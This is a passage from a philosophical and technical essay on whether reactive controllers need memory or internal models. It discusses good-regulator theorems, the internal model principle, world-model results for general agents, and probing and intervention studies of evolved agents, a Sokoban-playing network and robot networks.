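A task can seem to require internal memory when it doesn't. In *Is an Embodied System Ever Purely Reactive?*, Izquierdo-Torres and Di Paolo (2005) gave a simple model agent a reactive controller and two tasks that would seem to an outside observer to require internal states: orienting itself by sight when its sensory input was inverted, and telling objects apart. They explained the agent's behaviour by studying both the controller's response at each instant and the agent's interaction with its surroundings over time. They concluded that what the agent had recently been doing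 played an important part in its behaviour, and that one can't deduce everything about an agent's behaviour from its controller alone.

A robot that can turn on the spot can face an object without using memory, even if its vision might swap left and right. Its rule is to keep turning clockwise until the object is dead ahead. Swapping left and right doesn't change what is dead ahead, so the rule works either way. The robot may turn further than necessary, but it doesn't have to find out whether its vision is inverted and remember the answer.

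The turning robot succeeds because the object is still there to find. In the corridor the light disappears, so while the robot can still see it, the robot has to do something that will make a difference later.

Nolfi (2002), in *Power and Limits of Reactive Agents*, also argued that agents without internal states can solve fairly complex tasks, partly by exploiting what emerges as they repeatedly sense and move. He thought there were many cases between purely reactive and purely representational agents. For example, an agent might store only what it has done, which could indirectly carry information about its surroundings. A wall-following robot that counts its wheel turns since the last corner has, in effect, measured the wall. Robot C's running total is another example.

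### From needing memory to needing a representation

The corridor task requires some kind of memory, because no rule can do better than chance if nothing in the robot or its surroundings preserves a trace of the light. It requires memory *inside* the controller only when the robot's body and surroundings can't preserve the trace, as in Kim's simulations. So the claim that a task needs internal memory depends on assumptions about how freely the robot can move and what marks it can leave.

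Even a memory that a robot needs for its task may not be a representation. Ziemke and Thieme denied that their robot's memory was a representation in the traditional sense. In the last of their mazes, the robot passed two lights and had to turn towards the side of the first and then away from the side of the second. Its network changed its connection strengths once in each run. In three of the four arrangements of the lights, facing a wall triggered the change, rather than seeing a light. The new strengths were the same in all three, so nobody could have worked out from them where the lights had been.

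This is good evidence that the new strengths weren't a record of the lights. It is weaker evidence that they represented nothing, since a state can be about what to do next. Ziemke and Thieme described the strengths as anticipating future behaviour instead of representing the past, and Millikan would count a state whose function is to direct behaviour as a representation.

The wall-hugging robot is a problem for the view that a stored bit represents the light simply because it preserves information until the robot needs it. The robot's distance from the wall does that too. Suppose someone pushes the robot across the corridor. If the push makes the robot wrong about the light, then its position was a representation outside the controller, like a knot tied in a handkerchief as a reminder. If the push only changes where the robot is, it is hard to see why a stray voltage that flips the stored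 bit would make the robot wrong about the light, rather than just change the position of a switch.

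## Must a good controller contain a model? The mathematical results

The corridor task needs one bit of memory. Some mathematicians and engineers have made the much stronger claim that any device which controls something well must contain a model of it. If that were true in any interesting sense, Brooks would have been wrong about even his simplest robots, and Watt's governor would contain a model of the steam engine.

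### A title and its proof

A 1970 cybernetics paper by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*, made the claim famous. Cybernetics is the study of control in machines and living things.

Suppose the weather is cold, mild or hot, and a regulator that can tell these apart sets a house's heating to high, low or off. Conant and Ashby called a regulator good if it makes the outcome, here the indoor temperature, as predictable as possible. They measured unpredictability by *entropy*, which is zero if the temperature is always the same and higher if it varies. If high heating in cold weather, low in mild and off in hot all produce 20 degrees, the entropy is zero and no regulator can do better. The weather then determines the setting, and they called such a regulator a model because its settings correspond to states of the weather.

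The proof applies only to good regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex", as Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. Suppose the house has two identical heaters and the regulator tosses a coin to decide which to use. The house stays at 20 degrees, but the weather no longer determines which heater is on.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) raise a more serious objection in *General agents contain world models*. The regulator's rule could assign the same action to every state. In a perfectly insulated house, the best setting might be "off" in all weathers. This rule would count as a model of the weather, although nobody could learn anything about the weather from it. The definition of "good" is odd too, since a house that is always at 50 degrees also has zero entropy.

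The rule in the proof is already reactive. The regulator reads the weather and responds, just as Robot A's action is a fixed function of its camera reading. So the theorem gives no reason to add a model to Robot A. Conant and Ashby concluded that it was pointless to design a regulator without first building a model, but their proof doesn't support this.

### Cancelling what no sensor measures

Control theorists have a more precise result, the *internal model principle*, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976. The simplest example is *integral control*, which engineers use in many ordinary devices.

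Let *x* be the number of degrees by which a room is above its target temperature. Sunlight warms the room by *d* degrees an hour, and a controller changes the temperature by *u* degrees an hour:

d*x*/d*t* = *u* + *d*

The controller has a thermometer but can't measure the sunlight. It could cool the room in proportion to the error, with *u* = −*kx*. The room then settles where *kx* equals *d*. If *d* is 2, the room stays two degrees too warm when *k* is 1 and half a degree too warm when *k* is 4. A larger *k* reduces the error but can't remove it, because without an error there would be no cooling.

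Integral control adds a stored quantity, *z*, which accumulates the error over time:

*u* = −(*kx* + *cz*), d*z*/d*t* = *x*

While the room is too warm, *z* rises, and the cooling increases with it. With positive *k* and *c*, the system settles only when *x* is zero and the cooling cancels the sunlight, so *cz* = *d*. If *d* is 2 and *c* is 0.5, *z* settles at 4. If clouds reduce *d* to 1, *z* settles at 2. The controller's output *cz* thus comes to equal the sunlight's effect, though no sensor measures that effect.

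When *x* is zero, *z* stays constant, as a constant disturbance does. In this sense, the controller contains a small copy of the process that generates the disturbance. The principle is that a controller needs such a copy to remove the error completely for every disturbance of a given kind, even if the room's properties differ slightly. For a sine-wave disturbance, the controller needs an oscillator (Ruffini, 2025, *The Algorithmic Regulator*).

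The condition "every disturbance of a given kind" matters because a controller that always cooled by two degrees an hour would cancel a *d* of 2 without storing anything. It would fail once a passing cloud changed *d*. The copy in the integral controller models only constant disturbances, so if *d* rises by 0.1 every hour, the room settles 0.2 degrees too warm.

There is a good case that *z* represents the sunlight. Once the system has settled, the thermometer reads the same as it would in a dark room with no disturbance, yet *z* keeps the cooler running to offset the sun's heat, which is a kind of decoupling. When a cloud blocks the sun, *z* stays too high for a while and the room gets too cold, which looks like an error about the sun.

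But if the cooler loses a fifth of its power, the controller compensates, and *z* settles at 5 instead of 4. Now *cz* is 2.5, although the sun still adds only two degrees an hour. So *z* is wrong if it is about the sun, but right if it is about how hard the cooler has to work. The second reading fits the controller's success better, since the room is still at exactly the right temperature. On Millikan's view, *z* could then be a pushmi-pullyu representation, which both reports the cooling required and commands it. The mathematics shows that the controller needs *z*, but it doesn't settle what *z* is about.

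### When the controller no longer needs to look

In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) examined the assumptions behind a general version of the principle. One is that once the system has reached its target, its inputs must not affect how the controller's state changes. The integral controller satisfies this assumption because *z* stays constant while *x* is zero, but a controller that has to keep reacting to random noise does not.

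Another assumption is that, once the system has settled, each state of the environment corresponds to exactly one state of the whole system. Baltieri and colleagues found this hard to justify. Without it, they could show that the controller models the whole system, including itself, but not that it models the environment alone.

Their definition of a model requires a correspondence that still holds after every step. Suppose the load on a pump goes through four stages in a fixed order, heavy at stages 1 and 3 and light at stages 2 and 4, while a controller alternates between a strong state and a weak state. The strong state corresponds to stages 1 and 3, and the weak state to stages 2 and 4. When the load moves from stage 1 to stage 2, the controller moves from strong to weak, so the correspondence still holds.

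We can also read the correspondence backwards. If the controller is in its strong state, the load must be at stage 1 or stage 3, and we could call this pair of possibilities the controller's belief about the load. Baltieri and colleagues proved that a model of this kind always allows such a reading if the system runs without outside input. The beliefs change as in Bayesian filtering, a standard method for tracking something hidden, except that they are lists of possibilities without probabilities.

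The pump controller would be a very limited reasoner, since it never uses observations to update its beliefs. They also stress that this kind of model is a mapping between two systems, made by someone describing those systems. An engineer who opened the controller would find a mechanism that alternates between two states, with no separate part that is the model.

### Information without formulas

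The pump controller's state carries information about the load without containing a symbol for it. Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling had already built a theory of robot design, called *situated automata*, on this idea. By their definition in *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems* (1990), a machine state carries the information that *p* if *p* holds in every possible situation where the machine is in that state.

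They wanted to keep the precision of logic without making the robot prove theorems while it moved. A designer writes down facts about the environment and the conditions the robot has to track. A compiler then does the logical reasoning in advance and produces a circuit that updates its state in a fixed amount of time.

In one of their examples, part of a machine stores a number and a bit that shows whether the number is valid. If the bit is 1 and the number is 14, that part of the machine carries the information that a person named Fred is at least 14. The designer tells the compiler that people can vote at 18. The compiler can then add a bit that is 1 when the number is valid and at least 18, and when this bit is 1, it carries the information that Fred can vote. The finished machine has no symbolic label for Fred and no formula about voting.

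Rosenschein also proved that such a machine can keep its information correct if the designer's description of the world is true. The first state must be correct, and each later state may carry only what follows from the previous state and the new input.

This is useful for engineering, but it makes the theory a poor account of representation. Information in this sense can't be false, and Dretske's strict notion of indication had the same problem. Robot A's signal carries the information that a blue object is ahead if the designer rules out holograms and coloured lenses as possible situations, but not if she includes them. If a hologram appears in a room where she had ruled them out, her description of the world was false, but the theory gives no way to determine whether the signal was false too.

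The 1990 report describes a probabilistic version, in which a state need only make a condition likely. This version allows for error but makes it harder to combine the parts of a machine. For example, Robot A's signal might make a blue object very likely, while another state, which comes on only in the hologram room, makes it very unlikely.

### Two sets of beliefs for one thermostat

Virgo and colleagues wanted a theorem that covered every good regulator, including simple robots that seem to have no model. They treat the regulator and its environment as two systems that change in steps. At each step, the regulator acts according to its state, the environment changes, and the regulator updates its state from a sensor reading.

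An observer chooses a *good set*, which contains the acceptable combinations of device state and environment state. A *regulating set* is a nonempty subset of the good set that the system never leaves once inside. The device is a good regulator if a regulating set exists.

The observer can attribute beliefs to the device with a *belief map*, which lists, for each state of the device, the environment states that occur with it in the regulating set. The observer interprets the device as believing that the environment is in one of those states. These beliefs change much as a careful person's would. After an action and an observation, they can rule out some environment states. They may keep more states than necessary, as when a person forgets a detail, but they never exclude one that could still be the actual state.

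By the theorem, a device is a good regulator if and only if an observer can attribute beliefs to it that change in this way and always imply that its goal is being met. The proof is short because the regulating set and the belief map contain the same pairs of states, listed in two ways.

Suppose a thermostat must keep a room between 19 and 22 degrees. The room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree per step when it is off. After each step, the thermostat reads the temperature and turns the heater on if the reading is 20 or below, and off otherwise.

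If the heater is on at 20 degrees, the room warms to 21 and the heater turns off. The room then cools to 20, and the heater turns on again. The two combinations (on, 20) and (off, 21) therefore form a regulating set. On this reading, the thermostat believes that the room is at exactly 20 degrees whenever the heater is on and 21 whenever it is off.

There is also a larger regulating set. From (off, 20), the system goes to (on, 19) and then to (on, 20). From (on, 21), it goes to (off, 22) and then to (off, 21). The set leaves out only (off, 19), which leads to 18 degrees, and (on, 22), which leads to 23.

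| State of the thermostat | Belief on the smallest regulating set | Belief on the largest regulating set |
|---|---|---|
| on | 20 degrees | 19, 20 or 21 degrees |
| off | 21 degrees | 20, 21 or 22 degrees |

Both readings satisfy the theorem, as do seven others between them. The two also differ on what counts as an error. Suppose the heater is on at 20 degrees and somebody briefly opens a window, so the room drops to 19. On the first reading, the thermostat now has a false belief, while on the second its belief is still true. The thermostat and everything it does next are the same on both readings.

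### How free the observer is

The observer's freedom to choose which beliefs to attribute depends partly on the goal. If the goal is made stricter, so that the same thermostat has to keep the room at 20 or 21 degrees, only the smallest regulating set remains, and the observer has to attribute exact beliefs rather than vaguer ones.

Robot C allows fewer readings than the thermostat, even with an ordinary goal. Suppose the observer counts it as a failure only if the robot stops to charge anywhere but its station. Nothing corrects the robot's running total, so if the total is off by two metres, the robot will eventually stop two metres from the station. No regulating set can include that combination of total and position, so any reading that gives the robot a belief about its position must use the position recorded in the total. The thermostat allows several readings because it keeps checking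 the temperature and can recover from many starting points.

The same method helps with the integral controller. If only a perfectly steady temperature counts as good, and the observer treats the cooler's power as fixed, each value of *z* corresponds to exactly one strength of sunlight. If the observer allows the power to vary, each value corresponds to many combinations of sunlight and power. The observer then attributes to the controller a belief about how hard the cooler has to work, which is the better attribution when the cooler is failing.

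Virgo and colleagues use a doorstop to show how little their theorem can require. A doorstop has one state, no sensors and no actions, but it holds the door open. They attribute to it the unchanging belief that the environment is in one of the states in the regulating set. They call this model trivial and doubt that anyone should take it seriously. At the other extreme, they mention a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue and affect where she looks next.

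The simple robots that seemed to refute Conant and Ashby therefore have models in the new sense, though these may be as trivial as the doorstop's. So the theorem can't show that Brooks's robots had the kind of model he denied. Virgo and colleagues describe their approach as taking a stance towards a system, in Dennett's manner, and they say that someone else could attribute different beliefs to the same device. The observer chooses where the device ends and the environment begins, what the goal is, and which regulating set to use, but whether a regulating set exists depends on how the device and its environment behave.

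### Regulation as compression

An ordinary on/off thermostat never settles at one temperature, so it has no internal model in the control theorist's sense. Ruffini proposed a looser definition under which it does. He measured the complexity of a record, such as a list of temperatures, by the length of the shortest program that could produce it. A good regulator makes this record simpler than it would be with the regulator turned off. For example, a program that produces "20, 21, 20, 21" and so on can be much shorter than one that produces a list of temperatures that follow the weather.

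Let Δ be the reduction in complexity, in bits. Ruffini says that a regulator contains a model of the world if knowing the regulator's program shortens the best description of the world. If *M* is the number of bits this saves, he proved that the probability of any particular pair of world and regulator, given the record, is at most

*C* × 2^*M* × 2^(−Δ)

where *C* is a constant. Each bit by which *M* falls short of Δ halves this limit. So if the regulator greatly simplifies the record, pairs that share little information are improbable.

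The theorem's probabilities come from a rule that treats long programs as unlikely before anyone has looked at the world, which limits what the theorem can establish. Imagine a machine that prints zeros while someone holds down a button and random digits otherwise. A weight on the button makes the output far simpler, although the weight's program is too short to share much information with the machine. The theorem counts this pair as improbable because the machine is complicated, but that doesn't help someone who can already see both.

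Shared information, like correlation, is symmetric, so on this definition the house would also contain a model of the thermostat. Ruffini claims only that the regulator behaves as if it had an objective and a plan, not that it contains a working copy of the world or a separate planner.

### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens and colleagues asked what an agent needs in order to achieve many different goals. They presented their result as an answer to Brooks's view that intelligent behaviour doesn't require an explicit model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the meaning of "world model" "surprisingly ambiguous". Richens and colleagues use the term for an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from any given state to any other, which is enough to simulate the environment.

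The goals in their proof can have several stages, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher. They assume that the agent can see the full state of its environment, that it can get from any state to any other, and that it does reasonably well compared with the best possible agent. They then show that somebody could work out the world model just by giving the agent different goals and watching what it does.

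Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door 70 per cent of the time. We let the robot choose whether to aim for at most *r* openings in 100 pushes or more than *r*, and its first move shows its choice. When *r* is 50, the best choice is "more than 50". When *r* is 90, it is "at most 90". As *r* rises, a perfect agent switches at 70, so we can learn the probability from its choices without looking inside the robot.

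For a true probability *P* and an estimate *P̂*, the error satisfies

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))]

Here *n* is the largest number of stages in the goals, and *δ* is the largest proportion by which the agent's success rate may fall below the best possible. If *P* is 0.7, *n* is 101 and the agent is perfect, the estimate is off by at most about 0.065. If the agent succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent, the maximum error rises to about 0.092. So even an agent that often fails must encode an accurate model if it can handle goals with enough stages.

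They tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. The average error of the recovered model still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

A second theorem covers agents that only have to bring about a result with their next action. Nobody can recover any part of the world model from the behaviour of a perfect agent of this kind. The agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work, and that can be the same action whether it works 70 per cent of the time or 7 per cent.

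*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the first theorem to agents that can only partly observe their environment and to agents that choose partly at random. An agent that randomises still needs a model, though the model recovered from it is less accurate.

These theorems don't apply to Robots A, B and C, which can't take a new goal. They don't show that Allen had a model either, because Allen could only do a few things. They are a stronger objection to Brooks's hope that his approach would eventually explain human intelligence, since people can pursue a great many goals with several stages. Brooks could still reply that the model needn't be central, explicit or symbolic, which is consistent with the proof.

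The proof also doesn't require the agent to use a model. An enormous table listing the best action for every goal and every history would meet the theorem's conditions. We could recover the world model from its entries, but looking up an entry involves no prediction. Richens and colleagues likewise say they have proved that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it.

### Facts about the device and choices by the observer

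All of these results combine something that is true of a system with something that a person describing it has to supply.

| Result | True of the system itself | Supplied by the observer |
|---|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby | Its state determines what the simplest best regulator does | The decision to call this a model |
| Internal model principle | The controller reproduces the way the disturbance changes | Which disturbances it has to cancel |
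| Rosenschein and Kaelbling | A condition holds whenever the machine is in a certain state | Which situations count as possible |
| Virgo and colleagues | The device can stay within certain combinations of states | The boundary, the goal and the regulating set |
| Ruffini | The record is simpler with the regulator on | What to record, and what counts as "off" |
| Richens and colleagues | The agent's choices reveal how the environment works | Which states, actions and goals to consider |

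Of the three results, the one by Richens and colleagues depends least on interpretation, because the recovered probabilities must match the real environment, and the one by Virgo and colleagues depends most, as the thermostat shows. The internal model principle is in between, because an engineer can measure *z* and check that it cancels the disturbance, but has to decide whether to describe *z* as being about the sun or the cooler.

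A theorem about behaviour can't show how a particular agent produces that behaviour. The enormous table and an agent that simulates the results of its actions could make the same choices. To tell them apart, someone would have to change their internal states and see how their choices are affected.

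## What has been found inside evolved and trained controllers

Engineers can explain every part of Robot A because somebody wrote its program. Simulated evolution and training instead adjust anywhere from a few dozen to billions of numbers until a controller performs well, and leave no explanation of what any of the numbers do. Researchers can therefore test part of the dispute experimentally by looking for representations in controllers that nobody designed to have them.

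### Reading a state and changing it

Researchers mostly use two tests. In *decoding*, they record a controller's internal state in many situations and check whether they can work out some fact about the world from it, usually by training a *probe*, a small program that learns to predict the fact from the state. In *intervention*, they change the internal state and check whether the controller's behaviour changes as they would expect if the state represented that fact.

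A successful probe proves little by itself, because the probe may be computing the information rather than reading it from the controller. Baker and colleagues point out that the signals leaving the retina already contain enough information to identify an object, but that making the object's identity easy to read off takes much more processing. A powerful probe could do that processing, and a researcher might then wrongly attribute it to the controller. Researchers therefore prefer *linear* probes, which only add up weighted values, and they check how well the same kind of probe does on the raw input.

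A controller may not use information that is easy to decode from it, just as Robot A's program never reads its accurate map. In a large network, some states will also match a given fact by chance, a problem Landau and Keren raised about comparing whole networks.

Intervening on a state can show that a controller uses it. Robot C has already passed this test, because adding one to its number for metres east made it stop a metre west of its station. But Robot A also passes both the probe test and the intervention test. A probe could predict from its signal whether there was blue in front of the camera, and an engineer who switched the signal on in an empty room would make the laser fire. We would expect the laser to fire whether the signal meant *blue object*, *blue light* or just *fire*. An intervention tells us more about content when it changes a series of actions that have little in common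 except that they fit the supposed content.

### An agent that catches circles

Randall Beer (2003), in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, analyzed a simulated agent that catches falling circles and avoids falling diamonds. The agent moves left and right while an object falls towards it. Its eye has seven rays spread over 30 degrees, and each ray gives a stronger signal the closer the object is. The rays feed seven sensory neurons, which connect to five interneurons, and these connect to two motor neurons.

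In simplified form, the state *s* of each neuron follows the equation

τ d*s*/d*t* = −*s* + *I*

where *I* is the neuron's total input and τ determines how slowly it responds. The neurons lag behind their inputs, so the network's state depends partly on what has just happened.

An evolutionary program varied the agents' connections and other settings, and favoured those that ended up close to circles and far from diamonds. After 80 generations, the best agent scored 99.83 per cent on the 24 drops used during evolution and 97.08 per cent on 10,000 random ones.

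This agent first centres the object in its view and then scans back and forth across it. With a circle, the scans narrow until the agent is directly underneath. With a diamond, the agent eventually makes a large movement away. It responds mainly to width. The circles were 30 units wide and the diamonds about 42, and in tests with other shapes the agent changed from catching to avoiding at a width of about 33. When Beer swapped the circle for a diamond during its fall, or the reverse, he found no single moment when the agent committed to catching or avoiding. The swap would stop affecting the outcome for a while and then affect it again, until very late in the fall.

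Beer explained the scanning by calculating how fast the agent would end up moving if the object stayed fixed at each point in its view. At some points the agent would move towards the object, and at others it would move away. Because its neurons respond with a lag, the agent overshoots the middle and swings back. With a circle, it eventually comes to rest in a central region, but a diamond produces larger regions that drive the agent away.

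Beer used this explanation to predict what would happen if he cut a connection between two interneurons. During the last scan before a catch, one of them inhibits the other, which has been driving the agent to the right. When Beer cut the connection at that moment, the agent went past the circle and avoided it, as he had predicted.

Beer found no circle or corner detectors, and no evidence that any combination of interneurons stood for the object's width. The same interneurons were active at several points in both circle and diamond trials. Cutting the connection showed that the interneurons affect how the agent moves, but Beer denied that this made them representations. He compared the agent's mistakes to a juggler's mistimed throw, which is a loss of coordination rather than a false report.

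A defender of representation could correctly point out that the agent responds to width, so something must carry information about width to its motors. Some of that information may be in the agent's position under the object, just as the wall-hugging robot's position indicated which way to turn. Beer thought the difference between circles and diamonds emerged only from the network, the body and the falling object together. Andy Clark, in *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, called the analysis a tour de force. But Beer saw "some truth" in the objection that his task wasn't representation-hungry, in Clark and Toribio's sense, because the object is always in view.

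### Measuring what the sensors leave out

In *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012) used a similar task. Blocks fall diagonally across a grid, and the agent has to catch those two squares wide and avoid those four squares wide. It has four sensors with a gap in the middle. Only three of the eight patterns these sensors can produce identify the block's size, so the agent usually has to combine readings from different moments.

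They measured representation by a quantity *R*:

*R* = *H*(*E* : *M* | *S*)

*R* is the number of bits we learn about the environment *E* from the internal state *M* when we already know the sensor readings *S*. Suppose a block is equally likely to be moving left or right, and the current reading fits both. If the agent's internal state always records the direction, *R* is one bit. If the state only copies the sensors, as a digital camera's does, *R* is zero.

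This is close to measuring decoupling in bits. Robot A's signal scores zero, Robot B's switch scores something, and Robot C's total scores higher.

Marstaller and colleagues evolved two types of network on the task and found that *R* increased as the networks adapted. They concluded that we should expect evolution to produce representations when a task is complex enough.

Marstaller and colleagues' measure, *R*, is more selective than ordinary correlation, but it is still a correlation, so an agent that stored an old sensor reading and never used it could have a positive *R*. The increase in *R* during evolution suggests that the stored information was useful, though changing that information and seeing whether the agent's behavior changed would be better evidence. Marstaller and colleagues also say that representations in their sense can misrepresent. But *R* is an average over many situations,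 so it can't be used to tell whether a particular state is wrong on a given occasion.

None of this refutes Beer. His agent could keep looking at the object, whereas theirs had to carry information forward. Beer was also looking for an identifiable state that stood in for width, but *R* can be high when the information is spread across many neurons that can't be interpreted individually. Beer's network might well have a positive *R*, since its lagging neurons preserve traces of earlier inputs. In a talk, *Information and dynamics in brain-body-environment systems*, he described information theory and dynamical systems theory as different lenses on the same system. He thought we should ask what each explains, not which is right.

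### Crickets and desert ants

A female cricket finds a mate by walking towards a male's song. She seems to have two problems to solve, recognising her own species' song and working out where it is coming from. In the 1990s Barbara Webb built wheeled robots to test whether one simple mechanism could solve both.

A cricket's ears are on her front legs and connected by an air-filled tube, so sound reaches each eardrum both from outside and from inside, through the tube. The two waves reinforce or cancel each other depending on where the sound comes from, but this indicates direction well only near the pitch of the male's song. Webb gave her robot two microphones, a circuit that imitated this effect, and a rule for turning towards the side that responded first. The robot found a loudspeaker playing the song, although it had no separate part for recognising the song. Sounds at the wrong pitch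 didn't give it a reliable direction to follow.

In *Can robots make good models of biological behaviour?*, Webb (2001) discusses how two systems can behave the same way but have different mechanisms, which limits what such a robot can prove. Her robot shows that finding a singing male doesn't require a separate recogniser, but real crickets might still have one. In 2015, Stefan Schöneich and colleagues described brain cells in female crickets that respond selectively to the rhythm of the song.

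Desert ants are much more like Robot C. An ant may wander a long way for food and then run almost straight back to its nest. If somebody moves it before it sets off, it runs in the direction and for the distance that would have taken it home from the original spot, and then starts searching. In an experiment published in 2006, Matthias Wittlinger and colleagues changed the length of ants' legs after they had reached the food. Ants on stilts, which took longer steps, ran too far, and ants with shortened legs stopped too soon. The ants evidently measured distance by something like counting steps.

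A record of steps helps an ant only because it usually corresponds to the distance home. On Millikan's and Shea's accounts, the ants on stilts were therefore wrong about how far they had run. Most people would find it natural to say the same, though one could instead say that the ants took the right number of steps.

Biologists have also found part of the mechanism. In fruit flies, a patch of activity moves around a ring of brain cells as the fly turns, like a compass needle. When researchers use light to shift this patch, walking flies tend to turn in a way that brings it back to where it was. The heading signal therefore passes both tests. In 2017 Webb and others proposed a circuit for the rest of the mechanism, based on the anatomy of a bee's brain. In their model, cells for different compass directions add up how far the bee has flown in each. They had recordings of cells that signal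 direction and speed, but the cells that store the total were a hypothesis.

### Plans in a network that pushes boxes

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned to play on an eight-by-eight board with four boxes. It learned from rewards, without a built-in planning procedure or model of the game. After 250 million moves of training, it solved 97.3 per cent of puzzles it had never seen.

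The network is not purely reactive, because its three layers have memory that lasts from one move to the next. It updates the layers three times before each move. Each layer has 32 numbers for each square of the board.

Bush and colleagues probed for two facts about each square. One was whether the player would step onto it later in the game and, if so, from which direction. The other was whether a box would leave it and, if so, in which direction. Each fact had five possible values, the four directions and "never". The probes were linear and used only the 32 numbers for that square, yet they did far better than probes that used the raw board. Adding the numbers for neighbouring squares hardly helped.

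Drawn on the board, the decoded directions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes often grew forwards from a box and backwards from a target at the same time. If the player had to stand still for the first five moves, the probes' predictions became more accurate, as if the network had used the time to improve its plan.

They then designed puzzles in which the player could take a short route or a longer one. Without intervention, the network took the short route. To change this, they added the pattern of 32 numbers that the probe had learned for "never" to the network's numbers for squares on the short route. They also added the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted an attempt as a success only if the network then solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they did the same with patterns from untrained probes.

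| Layer changed | Player takes long route | Same, untrained probe | Box takes long route | Same, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Disturbing the network at random with untrained probes was sometimes enough to push it off the short route, although results varied widely. The trained probes worked much more often, especially in the third layer. This is far better evidence of content than a shot from Robot A, because changing the numbers for a few squares led the network to carry out a different solution over many moves.

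Bush and colleagues concluded that the network plans, which by their definition includes evaluating possible plans by predicting their consequences. The evidence for evaluation is weaker than the rest. It consists mostly of examples in which a decoded route ran into a problem and then changed, and a process that only extends arrows across free squares might sometimes look the same. The states could also be commands about what to do at each square instead of predictions about what will happen there, or, on Millikan's view, both.

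The network's designers also helped it by giving it a symbolic description of the board that identified each square's contents, so it didn't have to find the boxes in a camera image. They matched the network's layout to the board too, which suited a game where most changes involve neighbouring squares. When Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of network on a version of Pac-Man, they found little sign that it represented the player's route for the rest of the game. They had some success only with a probe for the next 16 moves.

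In an additional experiment that matters more for reactive agents, they trained a network with no memory on Sokoban, so its move depended only on the current board. Probes could still decode the same two facts, and they became more accurate over roughly the first ten of the network's 24 blocks of processing. Interventions also worked, particularly in the first block, although the added patterns had to be four times as strong. These results are preliminary, but they suggest that a controller can be reactive in the strictest sense and still form something like a plan, which it discards after each move and works out again from the new board.

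### Robots that follow instructions

Some robots now run on large networks that turn a camera image and a written instruction into arm movements. One such network, OpenVLA, has about seven billion parameters but uses only the current image and the instruction, so it too is strictly reactive.

In 2025 Hong Lu and colleagues probed OpenVLA while it picked up a bowl and put it on a plate in simulation. They decoded the properties of objects, the relations between them and the state of the current action with more than 90 per cent accuracy in most layers. They had expected facts about objects to appear in earlier layers than facts about actions, but found no such pattern. The camera image already shows where the bowl is, so high accuracy doesn't show that the network uses these facts to move the arm.

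In the same year, Bear Häon and colleagues found directions inside networks of this type that were associated with ideas such as speed and upward movement. Strengthening these directions changed how the robot moved. This shows that some interpretable states affect behaviour, but a state that makes an arm move faster could just be part of a command. A better test of whether such a network represents objects would be to change the state for "the bowl is on the left" and see whether the robot reaches left, both in that task and in others that involve the bowl.

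### Why Robot A gains nothing from this

These experiments are strong evidence that representations can appear without an engineer putting them there. The Sokoban network was trained only to earn rewards, yet it acquired states that concern future events and guide its choice of route. Beer's agent also came from an automatic search for good performance, but he found nothing in it that stood for a circle.

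These results don't apply to hand-written rules. A trained network has many intermediate steps between input and output, and researchers can discover that some of them track boxes or routes. Robot A only computes one average and compares it with a threshold, so a probe would find nothing else. A large network trained to behave exactly like Robot A might detect the edges of objects while computing whether to fire, but that wouldn't show that Robot A detects them too.

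## Whether a reactive agent can intend anything

The Sokoban network had states that guided its route many moves ahead. People also describe much simpler devices as trying to do something, which can have at least three meanings. A marble in a bowl *tends to an end*, because it settles at the bottom wherever it starts. A dog looking for its ball *pursues a goal*, because it will go around or under a fence to reach the ball. A person who decides on Monday to catch an early train on Friday *intends* to catch it, and so may turn down a party on Thursday night.

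### Machines that correct their own errors

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, argued that some machines have purposes. They called behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". They defined a goal as a final condition in which the machine reaches a definite correlation, in space or time, with another object or event. On their account, a torpedo that seeks its target is purposeful in itself. A clock is not, because its hands aren't moving towards any final condition, and neither is a gun, because somebody can fire it at random.

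The torpedo steers by *negative feedback*, meaning its remaining error controls how it turns. If the target is ten degrees to the left, the torpedo turns left, and it turns less sharply as the difference shrinks. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought scientists had come to distrust purposes mainly because a purpose seemed to be a later event causing an earlier one. Feedback avoids this problem because the error that steers the torpedo already exists when the torpedo turns.

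They also saw a similarity between machines and people. A machine that corrects too strongly overshoots its target, then overshoots further on the other side, and eventually misses. Similarly, when a patient with damage to the cerebellum tries to lift a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. This is evidence that people use feedback when they act on purpose, but it doesn't show that everything that uses feedback has a purpose.

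Rosenblueth and colleagues weren't consistent about whether purpose requires feedback. They wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require it, but they also classed a snake's strike at a frog as purposeful, and the strike is too fast for signals from the frog to correct it. Robot A's shot is similar, because a camera reading triggers it and nothing corrects it afterwards.

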